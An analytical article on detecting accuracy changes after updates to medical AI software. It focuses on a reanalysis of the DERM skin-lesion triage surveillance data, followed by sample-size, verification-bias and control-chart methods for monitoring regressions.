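The new version was less sensitive for men, missing about seven more of the 306 men's scans that showed cancer in the bones. This apparent subgroup regression may come from the choice of threshold rather than from the software. The new version's overall sensitivity of 85.8% is higher than its sensitivity for either men or women, which is impossible with a single threshold, so the researchers must have chosen different thresholds for the different groups. The AUROC for men also rose slightly, which supports this explanation. The study doesn't give the figures a hospital would get if it used one threshold for everyone.

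These figures leave out 29 scans on which an experienced doctor had at first missed the cancer, the cases where a second opinion would help most. Toilybayeva and colleagues show the scan of a 61-year-old woman in this group whose cancer only version 3.0 marked. But across all 29 scans, the average share of the skeleton that the program marked as cancerous fell from 0.47% to 0.32% after the update. This drop could be due to chance, and the average also fell in patients without cancer, so a lower threshold might compensate for it.

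### Test cases that the new version has already learned from

Testing both versions on the same cases isn't fair if the manufacturer has used those cases to train the new version. Lozan, Musholt and colleagues (2026), in *Training the diagnostic artificial intelligence in thyroid sonography*, tested a program that grades lumps in the thyroid on ultrasound. Their standard was the grade that an experienced surgeon gave without knowing the program's answer, corrected where pathology later contradicted it. The program first agreed with the surgeon on 128 of 176 lumps, or 73%. The hospital, in Mainz, then shared its scans, the surgeon's grades and the pathology results with the manufacturer, which trained an update on these and on data from elsewhere. The researchers ran the update on the same patients' scans and those of 23 new patients, and agreement rose to 210 of 227 lumps, or 93%.

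But 194 of the 227 lumps belonged to the earlier patients, whose answers the manufacturer already had. Lozan and colleagues acknowledge this bias. They also report that the update did not grade any lump worse than before. That result is much less reassuring for patients who may have been in the training data than it would be for new ones.

Only 33 lumps provide a fresh test of the new version. It agreed with the surgeon on 32 of them (97%), which is encouraging. But the researchers don't report the old version's results on those 33, and its agreement had varied between 63% and 87% from one batch of patients to the next, so some of the improvement could come from an easy batch.

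Testing an update on cases the manufacturer used to train it could hide a loss of accuracy on rare conditions. Suppose a hospital sends the manufacturer images of its ten unusual tumours and later tests the update on the same ten. The program may get them all right because it has learned those images, yet do worse than the old version on the next unusual tumour.

Repeated testing on the same images can also mislead, even if the manufacturer never trains on them. *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* (Vasilev, Rumyantsev and colleagues, 2025) follows Celsus, a Russian software product for breast screening, through successive updates. Testers in Moscow ran it on a fixed set of 100 mammograms and gave the developer feedback. If the results fell short, they asked for an update and tested it again. AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.91, but some of this rise may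 reflect updates that happened to suit those 100 mammograms. Scores from an expert who reviewed new random samples every month rose less, from 63.4 to 72.0 out of 100, although the two measures aren't directly comparable. Two of the paper's authors work for the developer.

Researchers can also test a new version only on cases the old one got wrong, which can show gains but not losses. Kumar, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence-enabled diagnostic assistance device*, tested qXR 3.2 on 522 chest X-rays from an English hospital trust. It missed one lung cancer. The team, which included employees of the manufacturer, ran version 4.0 on that X-ray, and it found the cancer. They don't report running version 4.0 on the 62 abnormal X-rays that version 3.2 had flagged correctly, where a loss would have appeared.

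### Clinical questions for successive language models

Paired comparisons are easier with language models, because anyone can put the same questions to two versions. *Comparative analysis of multimodal large language models GPT-4o and o1 versus clinicians* gives the share of correct answers to 1,426 questions about clinical cases for four OpenAI models:

| Specialty | Questions | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o | o1 |
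|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal medicine | 766 | 59.0% | 80.2% | 86.9% | 93.6% |
| Minor specialties | 390 | 62.8% | 85.6% | 91.5% | 95.4% |
| Paediatrics | 108 | 61.1% | 84.3% | 90.7% | 91.7% |
| Major surgery | 87 | 64.4% | 79.3% | 88.5% | 96.6% |
| Psychiatry | 75 | 60.0% | 82.7% | 84.0% | 97.3% |

Accuracy did not fall in any specialty at any step. Paediatrics gained the least from the last step, with one more correct answer, while psychiatry gained ten. *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* also found no significant difference between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in paediatrics.

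Earlier upgrades brought larger gains. *Advancing medical AI* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), by a Taiwanese team, tested three models on 1,188 questions from medical licensing exams. GPT-3.5 answered 65.7% correctly, GPT-4 95.7% and GPT-4o 96.7%, and both newer models beat GPT-3.5 in every subject. In *Comparative Performance of Medical Students, ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4.0 in Answering Questions*, GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 by at least 10% in every subject on a Brazilian exam. But gains were uneven in *Evaluating the role of large language models in supporting patient education*, in which doctors rated answers to patients' questions about radiology procedures. Newer models improved less on complex procedures, such as X-ray imaging of blood vessels with injected dye, than on simpler ones.

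One comparison did find a fall in accuracy on one type of question. In August 2025, Majchrowicz, Boczkowski and colleagues tested ChatGPT-4 and ChatGPT-5 on 120 questions from a Polish specialist exam (*Artificial Intelligence in Cardiology Examination*, 2026). The overall score rose from 77.5% to 79.2%. The score on clinical cases rose from 69.0% to 77.6%, but the score on theoretical questions fell from 85.5% to 80.6%.

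Majchrowicz and colleagues published every answer, so the flips can be counted. The newer model had three negative flips and no positive ones on the 62 theoretical questions, and two negative flips and seven positive ones on the 58 clinical questions. If both directions are equally likely, three flips will all go the same way one time in four. The researchers also asked each question only once, and a language model may answer differently the second time. The lower theory score is therefore weak evidence that the newer model knew less theory. It is also unclear which older model they tested, because they call it ChatGPT-4 in most of the paper but ChatGPT-4o in the table of answers.

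Exam questions can also favour newer models. The Polish questions and official answers were on a public website, so a later model is more likely to have been trained on them. That training could raise its score without improving how it handles a new patient.

### Comparisons that are missing

Published comparisons are probably not a representative sample of updates. Researchers need the manufacturer's cooperation, or at least access to both versions, and a company has little reason to help with a test that might embarrass it. Journals may also prefer a clear improvement to a mixed result. The effect is hard to estimate because nobody knows how many comparisons remain unpublished.

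Manufacturers' own tests often don't show how an update changes accuracy on the same images. *Performance evaluation methods for improvements at post-market* lists tests of successive versions of products cleared in the United States. For Viz ICH, which detects bleeding in the brain, specificity rose from 90% to 96%, but the first version was tested on 261 images and the second on 387, so this was not a paired comparison. For Transpara 1.5 and 1.7, the list gives no accuracy figures.

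The other weakness is that some groups are very small. Of the 12,890 people in the Dhaka study, only nine were contacts of tuberculosis patients and had the disease themselves, far fewer than a reliable test would need. *Hospital-wide survey of clinical experience with artificial intelligence* notes that Lunit's version 3 detected nine kinds of chest lesion instead of three, so the other six have no earlier figures for comparison. None of these studies cover software for skin lesions, such as DERM.

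Manufacturers also often replace a version before outsiders have finished evaluating it. The World Health Organization endorsed CAD4TB and qXR in 2021 on evidence from older versions, and by June 2022 both companies had released new ones. In MASAI, a large Swedish trial, radiologists found 29% more cancers at screening when they used Transpara 1.7. Larsen and colleagues think version 2.1 might find even more, but their results give little reason to expect fewer interval cancers.

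A hospital usually can't run an old version once the supplier has replaced it. Codlin and colleagues think screening programmes are unlikely to run two versions in parallel, which leaves before-and-after comparisons and tests on stored images. But a hospital that has kept the old version's scores can compare the versions without the old software. It can run the new version on the same stored images and compare the scores patient by patient, if it also knows which patients turned out to have the disease.

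## Surveillance of a skin-lesion product before and after an update

Manufacturers collect the data for a before-and-after comparison as part of post-market surveillance, the monitoring of devices in use, but they don't often publish results for each version. The London company Skin Analytics published them for DERM, its skin-lesion software. *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (Thomas, Hyde and colleagues, 2023) gives results from two English hospital trusts between July 2021 and October 2022. The company replaced version A with version B in April 2022.

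Version B referred every confirmed cancer and raised far fewer false alarms. The article's main table suggests that Version B also missed more pre-malignant lesions, although the text doesn't mention this.

### How DERM sorts lesions

Family doctors had sent the patients to an urgent pathway for suspected skin cancer, on which a specialist should see them within two weeks. At University Hospitals Birmingham and at West Suffolk, staff photographed each lesion with an iPhone and a dermoscope, a magnifying lens with its own light. DERM then gave the lesion one of seven labels:

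- Three of the labels are cancers: melanoma, squamous cell carcinoma and basal cell carcinoma.
- Three are treated as pre-malignant: Bowen's disease, in which abnormal cells are still confined to the outer layer of the skin; actinic keratosis, a rough patch caused by sunlight; and atypical naevus, an unusual-looking mole.
- The last is benign.

When a lesion passes the threshold for several labels, DERM reports the most dangerous one, even if another is more likely. For example, a lesion that is probably a harmless warty growth gets the label "melanoma" if its melanoma score passes the threshold. Patients could leave the urgent pathway only if DERM labelled all their lesions benign. A hospital dermatologist reviewed everyone else.

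Skin Analytics set the thresholds to reach a target sensitivity of at least 95% for melanoma and squamous cell carcinoma, and 90% for basal cell carcinoma, Bowen's disease and actinic keratosis. Thomas and colleagues list no target for atypical naevi.

A consultant dermatologist working with the company also checked every case that DERM had marked for discharge and could send the patient to the hospital anyway, so a miss by DERM didn't necessarily harm anyone.

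### Results for each version

| | Birmingham, A | Birmingham, B | West Suffolk, A | West Suffolk, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanomas labelled melanoma | 133 of 140 (95.0%) | 58 of 58 (100%) | 32 of 33 (97.0%) | 18 of 18 (100%) |
| Cancers labelled as a cancer | 722 of 752 (96.0%) | 178 of 180 (98.9%) | 149 of 150 (99.3%) | 68 of 68 (100%) |
| Benign lesions labelled benign | 1,408 of 2,851 (49.4%) | 1,333 of 1,815 (73.4%) | 153 of 376 (40.7%) | 276 of 394 (70.1%) |
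| Cancers and pre-malignant lesions referred | 1,667 of 1,784 (93.4%) | 673 of 770 (87.4%) | 316 of 333 (94.9%) | 222 of 248 (89.5%) |

Overall accuracy on the decision to refer, which is the sum of the last two rows, rose from 66% to 78% at both hospitals. The gain in specificity is too large to be due to chance. The gain in sensitivity for melanoma might be due to chance, since a program with a true sensitivity of 95% would catch all 58 melanomas about one time in twenty.

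Only the measure in the last row got worse. It counts a lesion as correctly referred if DERM gave it any label except benign. The article's abstract reports the other three measures but not this one.

### Subtracting the cancers

The last row combines cancers with pre-malignant lesions, but the referral rate for each can be calculated separately. Version B referred all 180 of Birmingham's cancers, including two that it labelled as Bowen's disease rather than cancer. It therefore referred 673 − 180 = 493 of the 590 pre-malignant lesions, or 83.6%.

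Version A of DERM referred between 915 and 945 of the 1,032 pre-malignant lesions. The exact number is unclear because the table doesn't show how many of the 30 Birmingham cancers without a cancer label DERM referred as pre-malignant and how many it called benign. The number is 915 if DERM referred all 30 as pre-malignant, and 945 if it called them all benign.

| Calculated from the published table | Version A | Version B |
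|---|---|---|
| Birmingham, pre-malignant lesions referred | 915 to 945 of 1,032 (88.7% to 91.6%) | 493 of 590 (83.6%) |
| West Suffolk, pre-malignant lesions referred | 166 or 167 of 183 (about 91%) | 154 of 180 (85.6%) |

The true figure for version A at Birmingham is probably near 90%, because the second reader's checks led to 11 cancers being found among the cases that DERM had marked for discharge there. The fall at Birmingham is too large to be due to chance. The fall at West Suffolk could be due to chance if it stood alone, but it is about the same size as the one at Birmingham.

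The published drop from 93.4% to 87.4% exaggerates the problem. Cancers, which DERM rarely misses, made up 42% of Birmingham's referable lesions under version A but only 23% under version B. If cancers had still made up 42%, the combined figure would have fallen to about 90.5%. Roughly half of the published drop therefore comes from the change in the mix of lesions, as it does at West Suffolk.

### Which lesions were responsible

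The main table pools all pre-malignant lesions, so it does not show which types DERM did worse on after the update. The full confusion matrices, which Thomas and colleagues put in a supplement, would settle this because they show the label DERM gave to each type of lesion. The main article and the company's other documents suggest, but do not establish, that DERM did worse on atypical naevi.

Skin Analytics' *Instructions For Use* (2025), the manual for hospitals, summarises surveillance at 11 British sites from April 2022 to September 2023. Sensitivity was over 90% for both Bowen's disease and actinic keratosis. If version B already had that sensitivity in its first six months, its sensitivity for the other pre-malignant lesions must have been much lower to bring the average down to 83.6%. It would be at most 71% if those lesions were a third of the pre-malignant group, and at most 58% if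 they were a fifth. The manual also describes a pooled analysis of three clinical studies, in which sensitivity was above 90% for Bowen's disease and actinic keratosis but only "above 65%" for atypical naevi.

This explains the low average better than it explains the decline. For instance, sensitivity for actinic keratosis could have dropped from 96% to 91% and still met its target.

DERM's rule of reporting the most dangerous label could explain the fall. Version A labelled 41% of the non-melanoma lesions at Birmingham as melanoma, and version B labelled 19% of them that way. Some pre-malignant lesions must have reached a dermatologist only because of a false melanoma label. Suppose that the thresholds for pre-malignant conditions miss 20% of these lesions in both versions. If 41% of the missed lesions get a melanoma label anyway, DERM fails to refer 12% of all pre-malignant lesions. If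 only 19% do, it fails to refer 16%. These figures are close to the Birmingham results, and they require no change in how well DERM recognises pre-malignant lesions.

### Could something other than the update explain it?

The two versions assessed different patients. Version A ran from July to April and version B from April to October, and people may go to their doctor about different lesions in summer. No hospital kept using version A for comparison, so anything else that changed at both trusts in spring 2022 could have contributed to the difference in results.

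Equipment can also affect results. In one of the company's trials, sensitivity for cancer was 97.5% with one dermoscope lens and 93.4% with another. The two trusts used the same model of lens throughout but two models of iPhone, and a small number of images came from an unapproved dermoscope.

More seriously, Thomas and colleagues left out lesions still awaiting a final diagnosis. Between version A and version B, cancers fell from 16% to 7% of the diagnosed lesions at Birmingham and from 21% to 11% at West Suffolk, while the share of pre-malignant lesions hardly changed. Skin cancer is unlikely to have suddenly halved at both hospitals. The more likely explanation is that a cancer entered the analysis only after a laboratory had examined the tissue, and many of version B's cancers were still waiting for this.

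The same delay could have made version B look worse on pre-malignant lesions. Lesions that DERM flagged were perhaps more likely to be biopsied, and so to be missing from the analysis, than lesions that DERM called benign and a dermatologist diagnosed by eye. But the effect would have to be large for version B to match even the lowest estimate for version A. About 270 pre-malignant lesions would have to be missing at Birmingham, all of them correctly flagged. That many could be missing, since version B assessed 3,603 cases there and the analysis includes 2,585 lesions, but many of the missing lesions must have been cancers.

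The case records at Birmingham offer a partial check, because they include patients without a final diagnosis. Under version A, 305 of 5,209 patients (5.9%) had a case that DERM marked for discharge, the second reader sent on, and the hospital dermatologist did not discharge. Under version B there were 356 of 3,603 (9.9%). Not all of these patients had a pre-malignant lesion, but the increase is what one would expect if version B missed more of them. (The totals given for West Suffolk are inconsistent, so the check doesn't work there.)

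The last possibility is that the company accepted the loss in exchange for fewer false alarms. Thomas and colleagues write that the company chose version B because it expected specificity to rise without a loss of sensitivity for cancer. At Birmingham, version B correctly labelled about 440 more benign lesions than version A would have at its old rate, but missed between 30 and 47 more pre-malignant ones. Many health services would accept that trade-off, because actinic keratoses are common and seldom become dangerous, and DERM's advice is to manage them locally. A dermatologist who follows patients with many atypical moles might disagree, since she may be relying on the software to send her those patients.

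The update probably lowered sensitivity for pre-malignant lesions, but this kind of surveillance can't establish by how much. Skin Analytics could measure the change by running version A on the stored images of version B's patients and subtracting one version's sensitivity from the other's, as Burgon and colleagues recommend. Thomas and colleagues report no such test, and outsiders would have to ask the company for the data.

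### Who would have noticed

The second reader was best placed to notice the change, but there was little sign of it in the daily work. At Birmingham, the share of lesions labelled benign that were in fact benign rose from 92.3% with version A to 93.2% with version B, partly because fewer of the lesions in the analysis needed referral. The second reader overturned 36.0% of discharges before the update and 39.6% after it, a difference that would be hard to notice from week to week.

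Thomas and colleagues conclude that DERM performed "at or above the expected level" for every malignant and pre-malignant type. Across both versions and both hospitals, however, DERM referred at most 88.6% of pre-malignant lesions, so it must have referred fewer than 90% of at least one pre-malignant type. The conclusion can still be literally true if the company stated no expectation for atypical naevi.

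Three of the six authors were employees of Skin Analytics and the other three were its clinical advisers. Five held shares or share options. The company funded the study and took part in its design, its analysis and the decision to publish. It deserves credit for printing the row that allows the calculation. The company's involvement may help to explain why nobody drew attention to that row, but it doesn't make the figures wrong.

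The article also argues that hospitals can now do without the second reader for low-risk lesions. It proposes testing whether DERM meets its skin cancer targets for at least six months at two or more sites. An update that missed more pre-malignant lesions would pass this test. The study's search for patients who came back would not have revealed these misses either, because it counted only those who returned with cancer.

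### Surveillance since 2022

Later data suggest that version B's perfect record on melanoma was partly luck. In the 2025 manual, sensitivity for melanoma from April 2022 to September 2023 was 95.2% (confidence interval 93.3% to 96.6%). These data cover all of version B's first six months, but they also include nine other sites and possibly a later version.

The newest results come from *Real-world performance of a CE Class III Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 poster by McLauchlan, Jacklin and colleagues, all of whom work for the manufacturer. The results cover 116,419 lesions from December 2023 to November 2025, 77.5% of which had a confirmed outcome. Sensitivity was 96.9% for melanoma, 98.1% for squamous cell carcinoma, 97.9% for basal cell carcinoma and 94.6% for pre-malignant lesions.

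The last figure, a sensitivity of 94.6% on biopsied lesions, could be much higher than DERM's sensitivity on all pre-malignant lesions, so it does not show that Skin Analytics has repaired the loss. The poster counts a lesion as pre-malignant only if a laboratory confirmed it, whereas the earlier study also accepted a dermatologist's diagnosis by eye. As a result, pre-malignant lesions make up 3% of the confirmed outcomes on the poster, compared with 23% in the earlier study. This introduces verification bias, because DERM tends to flag the same lesions that doctors choose to biopsy. The effect is strong among the poster's benign lesions, where DERM correctly labelled 87.1% of those that a dermatologist had diagnosed by eye but only 23.7% of those that were biopsied.

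McLauchlan and colleagues don't divide their results by version either, although the company released at least one during the period. Their sample is more than ten times as large as the earlier one, but it is less useful for judging an update. Skin Analytics' public web page, *Over 230,000 patients assessed across the UK*, compares results with targets, such as 98% against a target of 90% for basal cell carcinoma. A product's result can fall by several percentage points and still be above its target.

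The surveillance also shows little about how updates affect people with dark skin. The 2023 study had confirmed outcomes for only 94 lesions in patients with the two darkest of six skin types, including one cancer. DERM correctly labelled 39 of their 88 benign lesions, or 44%. About two thirds of the 94 lesions went through version B, so the expected figure would be around 65% if these patients had benefited from the update as much as everyone else. They seem to have gained less, though the study doesn't split the figure by version and Birmingham often failed to record skin type. The harm in this case is unnecessary appointments. In *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions*, NICE allows the health service to use DERM while the company gathers more evidence, and asks for a professional to review people with black or brown skin and for regular monitoring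 of performance.

### What the manual tells hospitals

Successive editions of the manual show what a hospital could have learned about atypical naevi from the document that comes with the product.

| Edition | Version | Minimum or target sensitivity for atypical naevi | Results by lesion type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 3 | At least 90% | None |
| 2023 | 3 | None | None |
| 2024 | 4 | None | None |
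| 2025 | 4 | None | Figures for three cancers; "above 65%" in older studies and "acceptable" in version 4 for atypical naevi |
| 2026 | 5.0 | None | Figures for three cancers, Bowen's disease and actinic keratosis; "above 65%" in older studies for atypical naevi |

Skin Analytics' *Instructions For Use* (2022) set minimum sensitivities of 90% or higher for six types of lesion, including atypical naevi. Skin Analytics' *Instructions for Use* (2023) has no row for atypical naevi, although the software was still version 3 and still used that label. The row is also missing from Skin Analytics' *Instructions for Use* (2024) and has not been restored since.

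The 2022 edition probably describes version B, because it covers a device in regulatory class IIa, and DERM entered that class in June 2022, while version B was in use. Neither document confirms this. If it is right, hospitals had a written minimum of 90% for every pre-malignant type that DERM can identify, while DERM was referring about 84% of pre-malignant lesions at the two trusts.

All five editions of the manual describe updates in the same two sentences. Skin Analytics manages them, and a hospital has to act only if an update changes the connection between DERM and the hospital's own system. DERM runs on the company's servers, so a new model that doesn't change the connection can apparently take effect without any action by the hospital. The manual doesn't commit Skin Analytics to telling users which types of lesion an update affects, though hospitals may learn this through their contracts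 or reports from the company. Thomas and colleagues recommend sharing performance reports every quarter and monitoring closely after a software change.

The current edition of Skin Analytics' *Instructions For Use* (2026) is much more informative than the early ones. Version 5.0 can use ordinary close-up photographs as well as dermoscope images, and the company gives separate results for each combination. With both kinds of image, sensitivity for melanoma is 96.5% and specificity for benign lesions is 78.1%. The figures are 96.0% and 77.5% with dermoscope images alone, and 97.1% and 51.1% with ordinary photographs alone. A breakdown like this would reveal a loss of accuracy among patients who lack the new input, such as the one Siddappa and colleagues found in emergency departments.

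The update is still hard to judge from the manual, which has no results for version 4 on the same images. The data behind the new figures are unpublished. The sensitivities that earlier editions defined as the "minimum acceptable" are now called targets. DERM can still label a lesion as an atypical naevus, but the table of results for version 5.0 has no row for that label. The manual repeats the figure of "above 65%" from the pooled clinical studies, which used earlier software. It also reports that DERM+, a variant that sorts lesions into high and low suspicion, detected 72.5% of severely dysplastic naevi, the most abnormal kind of atypical mole, compared with 95.9% of actinic keratoses.

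## How many cases it takes to see a drop

The DERM surveillance covered more than 8,500 lesions and still left doubt about how far sensitivity had fallen for one group of them. A single specialist has far fewer cases to go on. Suppose a dermatologist sees 60 confirmed cases of one type of skin cancer a year. If the old version of her software flags 90% of them and the new version flags 80%, the software will miss an average of 12 a year instead of 6.

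The yearly count of misses varies a lot by chance, so even a doubling of the miss rate can be hard to notice. With the old version, she would see nine or more misses in about one year in seven. With the new one, she would see eight or fewer in about one year in eight. She would learn almost nothing from a count of exactly nine, because it is about as likely with either version.

### Three sample sizes

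A sample-size calculation starts from two rates. The significance level, here 5%, is how often a test indicates a change when there is none. The power, here 80%, is how often it detects a real drop, so even a study of the right size misses the drop one time in five.

If she knows the old sensitivity exactly and looks only for a fall, the number of cases she needs with the new version is

n = [(1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.842 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) / 0.1]² ≈ 69

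The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 correspond to a one-sided 5% test and 80% power. The square roots measure how much chance affects the result at each sensitivity, and the 0.1 at the end is the size of the drop. Because that term is squared, small drops take many cases to detect. Detecting a fall to 85% would take about 250 cases, while a fall to 60% would show within about a dozen cases.

She would have her 69 cases after 14 months, but she rarely knows the old sensitivity exactly. If the old version flagged 54 of her 60 cases last year, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 80% to 95%. *Sample size calculation for data reliability and diagnostic performance*, a review for radiologists, calculates that estimating a sensitivity of 90% to within 5 points takes 692 patients if a fifth of them have the condition. That is about 138 patients with the condition, and she would need more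 than two years to see that many.

If she has to estimate both sensitivities, she can compare a period before the update with a period after it. For a two-sided test, which looks for a change in either direction, 1.96 replaces 1.645:

n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.85 × 0.15) + 0.842 × √(0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2)]² / 0.1² ≈ 199 in each period

She would therefore need more than three years of cases on each side of the update. DERM's version A was in use for nine months at the two English hospitals, so the supplier would probably have replaced the new version long before she collected enough cases.

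The third option is to run both versions on the same stored cases. Only the flips matter then. Suppose that 12% of the cases are negative flips and 2% are positive ones, which gives the same 10-point drop. The formula for McNemar's test, the standard test for paired results, appears in *Evaluation of different methods for the diagnosis of primary caries lesions*, a dental trial protocol:

n = [1.96 × √(0.12 + 0.02) + 0.842 × √(0.12 + 0.02 − 0.1²)]² / 0.1² ≈ 108

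She needs 108 stored cases, compared with 398 across the two periods. The size of the reduction depends on how much the two versions' errors overlap. If the versions made their errors independently, about 18% of cases would be negative flips and 8% positive flips, and she would need 202 cases. All three formulas are approximations, and exact calculations usually give somewhat larger numbers.

### Testing an archive, or running the new version unseen

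A clinic can test the new version on archived images before any patient depends on it, but old images may not resemble what the clinic's present cameras produce. To avoid this problem, the clinic can run both versions on each new patient and show doctors only the old version's output. At 60 cases a year, collecting 108 cases this way takes almost two years, though nobody acts on the new version's errors in the meantime.

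Both methods need correct diagnoses, but not for every lesion. The two versions' accuracy can differ only because of cases where they disagree, so *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) proposes that an auditor establish the correct answer only for those cases. In replayed tests on 785 pairs of models, none of them medical products, this took a median of 327 correct answers (or "labels"), compared with 2,906 when cases were checked regardless of disagreement. When the tests included a deliberate drop in accuracy, the alarm came after a median of 964 cases.

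In the earlier example of 10,000 lesions, the two versions disagreed on about 7%. At that rate, a clinic that photographs 2,000 lesions a year would have roughly 150 to re-examine, which a dermatologist could manage. She could also note each lesion's type, so the clinic wouldn't have to label the whole archive.

### Late and missing diagnoses

The calculations assume that the dermatologist learns the true diagnosis of every case immediately. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four AI systems at a large healthcare organisation. Outcomes reached the records within one to three days for a model that predicts transfer to intensive care, but took two to eight weeks for one that supports diagnosis in outpatient clinics. A missed skin cancer can take much longer to be discovered. Before the DERM study began, patients had returned to the Birmingham clinic with four lesions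 that proved to be cancer, and only one of the four was brought back within six months.

Some warning signs can be tracked without knowing patients' diagnoses. In Kopanitsa's study, missing and delayed inputs tended to increase before or alongside a decline in calibration. But the four models did not change during the study, so these signals reflect changes in the data they received. The signals can miss an update that makes a model worse at one type of cancer, because every input may still arrive complete and on time.

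Other lesions never get a confirmed diagnosis, because doctors seldom biopsy a lesion that both they and the software consider benign. This causes verification bias, in which the clinic confirms most of the cancers that the software caught but few of those it missed. *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology*, the DERM study, describes the problem as nearly universal in skin cancer research, because biopsying everyone would be unethical.

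The effect on the example is large. Suppose the clinic confirms every cancer the software flags but only a third of the cancers the software misses.

| | Cancers | Flagged and confirmed | Missed but confirmed | Apparent sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 60 | 54 | 2 of 6 | 96% |
| New version | 60 | 48 | 4 of 12 | 92% |

A 10-point fall now looks like a 4-point fall. Detecting it by comparing the periods before and after the update would take about 490 confirmed cases in each period, or around nine years of cases each.

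Verification bias can also distort an archive test in the opposite direction. If the clinic used the old version while it collected the images, the archive contains the cancers that version caught but few of those it missed. The test will then show many of the negative flips but miss many of the positive ones, so the new version will look worse than it is. The clinic can reduce this bias by establishing the diagnosis both for cases that only the old version flags and for cases that only the new version flags.

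### When treatment changes the outcome

Software that predicts future events has a further problem, because a successful warning can prevent the event. Suppose that 100 hospital patients would deteriorate without extra treatment. The software flags 80 of them, and treatment prevents deterioration in half of those flagged. The records then show 60 patients who deteriorated, of whom the software had flagged 40. Its sensitivity appears to be 67% when it is 80%.

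An update can change both the warnings and how staff respond to them. If the new version flags only 70 of the 100 patients, and staff prevent deterioration in only a fifth of those flagged, 86 patients deteriorate, 56 of whom the software had flagged. Apparent sensitivity is then 65%. It has fallen by only 2 points, although true sensitivity has fallen by 10 and 26 more patients have deteriorated. This distortion matters less to the dermatologist, because removing a melanoma usually confirms the diagnosis.

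Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated this effect. When alerts raised the probability of treatment by 16 points, measured sensitivity was wrong by about 40% of its true value, although the model had not changed. Their correction estimates how many events the model's alerts prevented and adds them back:

sensitivity = 1 − (events without an alert / (observed events + prevented events))

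In the first example this gives 1 − 20/(60 + 40), or 80%. The number of prevented events is hard to estimate because it depends on how well the treatment works for the patients who received it. If doctors chose those patients for reasons missing from the records, the estimate can be wrong, and no one can detect the error from the data. Withholding the software's output for randomly chosen patients would avoid the problem, but Ansari and colleagues point out that it may put those patients at risk.

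### False alarms across many subgroups

A department worried about missing a regression might test every subgroup it can define. If it tests 20 independent subgroups at the 5% level and nothing has changed in any of them, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each of the 20 subgroups is tested at 0.25%. This keeps the overall chance of a false alarm to about 5%, but the number of cases the dermatologist needs rises from 69 to 139, and the number of archived cases from 108 to 206. It is often better to choose a few subgroups before the update, based on where a miss would do the most harm.

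These calculations depend heavily on their assumptions. *Critical Care–Specific vs General-Purpose Large Language Models*, a recent plan, compares four models on intensive-care diagnoses and corrects for six comparisons. The researchers expected a difference of 18 points between two of the models and calculated that they needed 156 cases. But in their 30 pilot cases, one model alone was right in seven and the other alone in four, a difference of 10 points. With those figures and the same correction, McNemar's formula gives about 440 cases.

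Very large samples cause a different problem, because they can make even tiny drops statistically significant. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* notes that a statistically significant drop may be too small to matter to patients, so a manufacturer with tens of thousands of cases needs to decide in advance how large a loss would justify action.

### Checking after every case

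The dermatologist can start looking before reaching 69 cases by using a control chart, which plots a running measure of performance and raises an alarm when it crosses a limit. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* describes how a stricter limit causes fewer false alarms but delays the detection of real changes.

Charts that treat each month separately can be slow to show a modest drop. Schinkel, Boerman and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool*, ran a model in Amsterdam emergency departments for a year without showing doctors its output. The model predicts whether a blood culture will grow bacteria. Its monthly AUROC varied between 0.68 and 0.86 without crossing the chart's limits, and the researchers concluded that it was stable. They may be right, but with only about 34 positive cultures a month, chance alone could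 produce swings that large, and a real loss of several points would be hard to see among them.

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart carries evidence forward from one case to the next, so it is better suited to small, gradual changes. The dermatologist could keep one on paper, starting at zero, adding 6 points for each cancer the software misses and subtracting 1 for each it catches, but never going below zero. A miss changes the score more than a catch because misses are twice as likely at 80% sensitivity as at 90%, while catches are only slightly less likely.

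If she sets the alarm at 24 points, four misses in a row will trigger it. If sensitivity has fallen to 80%, the alarm comes after 46 cases on average, or about nine months. If sensitivity is still 90%, a false alarm comes every 430 cases on average, or about every seven years, so the chance of at least one within three years is roughly one in three. A department with 20 such charts, each receiving 60 cases a year, would get a false alarm about every four months.

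The chart can use a case only once somebody knows the outcome. *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* (2023) demonstrates the resulting delay with charts of survival after surgery at different hospitals. If a chart includes patients only after a fixed follow-up period, every signal comes later by that period. Charts that count each death as it happens can signal sooner. Gomon (2022), in *CGR-CUSUM*, also removed the need to guess the size of the change in advance, and tried the method on a Dutch register of joint replacements.

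Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, tested CUSUM charts on differences in error rates between patient groups. The patients were simulated, so the researchers knew when each shift began. At the main alarm limit they tested, the charts missed eight shifts and raised 27 false alarms. Both kinds of error depended more on the random set of simulated patients than on the disease. An alarm limit that works well in one hospital may therefore work badly in another.

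### Pooling hospitals

Ten hospitals that each saw 60 cases a year would together collect 199 cases in four months. For rare conditions, pooling may be the only way to get a useful answer. The DERM study had only 19 rare skin cancers from two hospitals. Version A labelled 13 of its 16 as melanoma or squamous cell carcinoma, and version B did the same for all three of its cases, but these numbers are far too small to compare the versions. By the time the study appeared, DERM had assessed lesions on eleven NHS pathways, including 5,385 confirmed cancers. If rare cancers were as common there as in the study, the company would have had about 90 of them.

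Hospitals that pool their results have to record which version produced each one, because they may not all update on the same day. Pooling can hide a local problem. If sensitivity falls by 10 points at one hospital in ten, for example because of its cameras, the pooled sensitivity falls by only 1 point.

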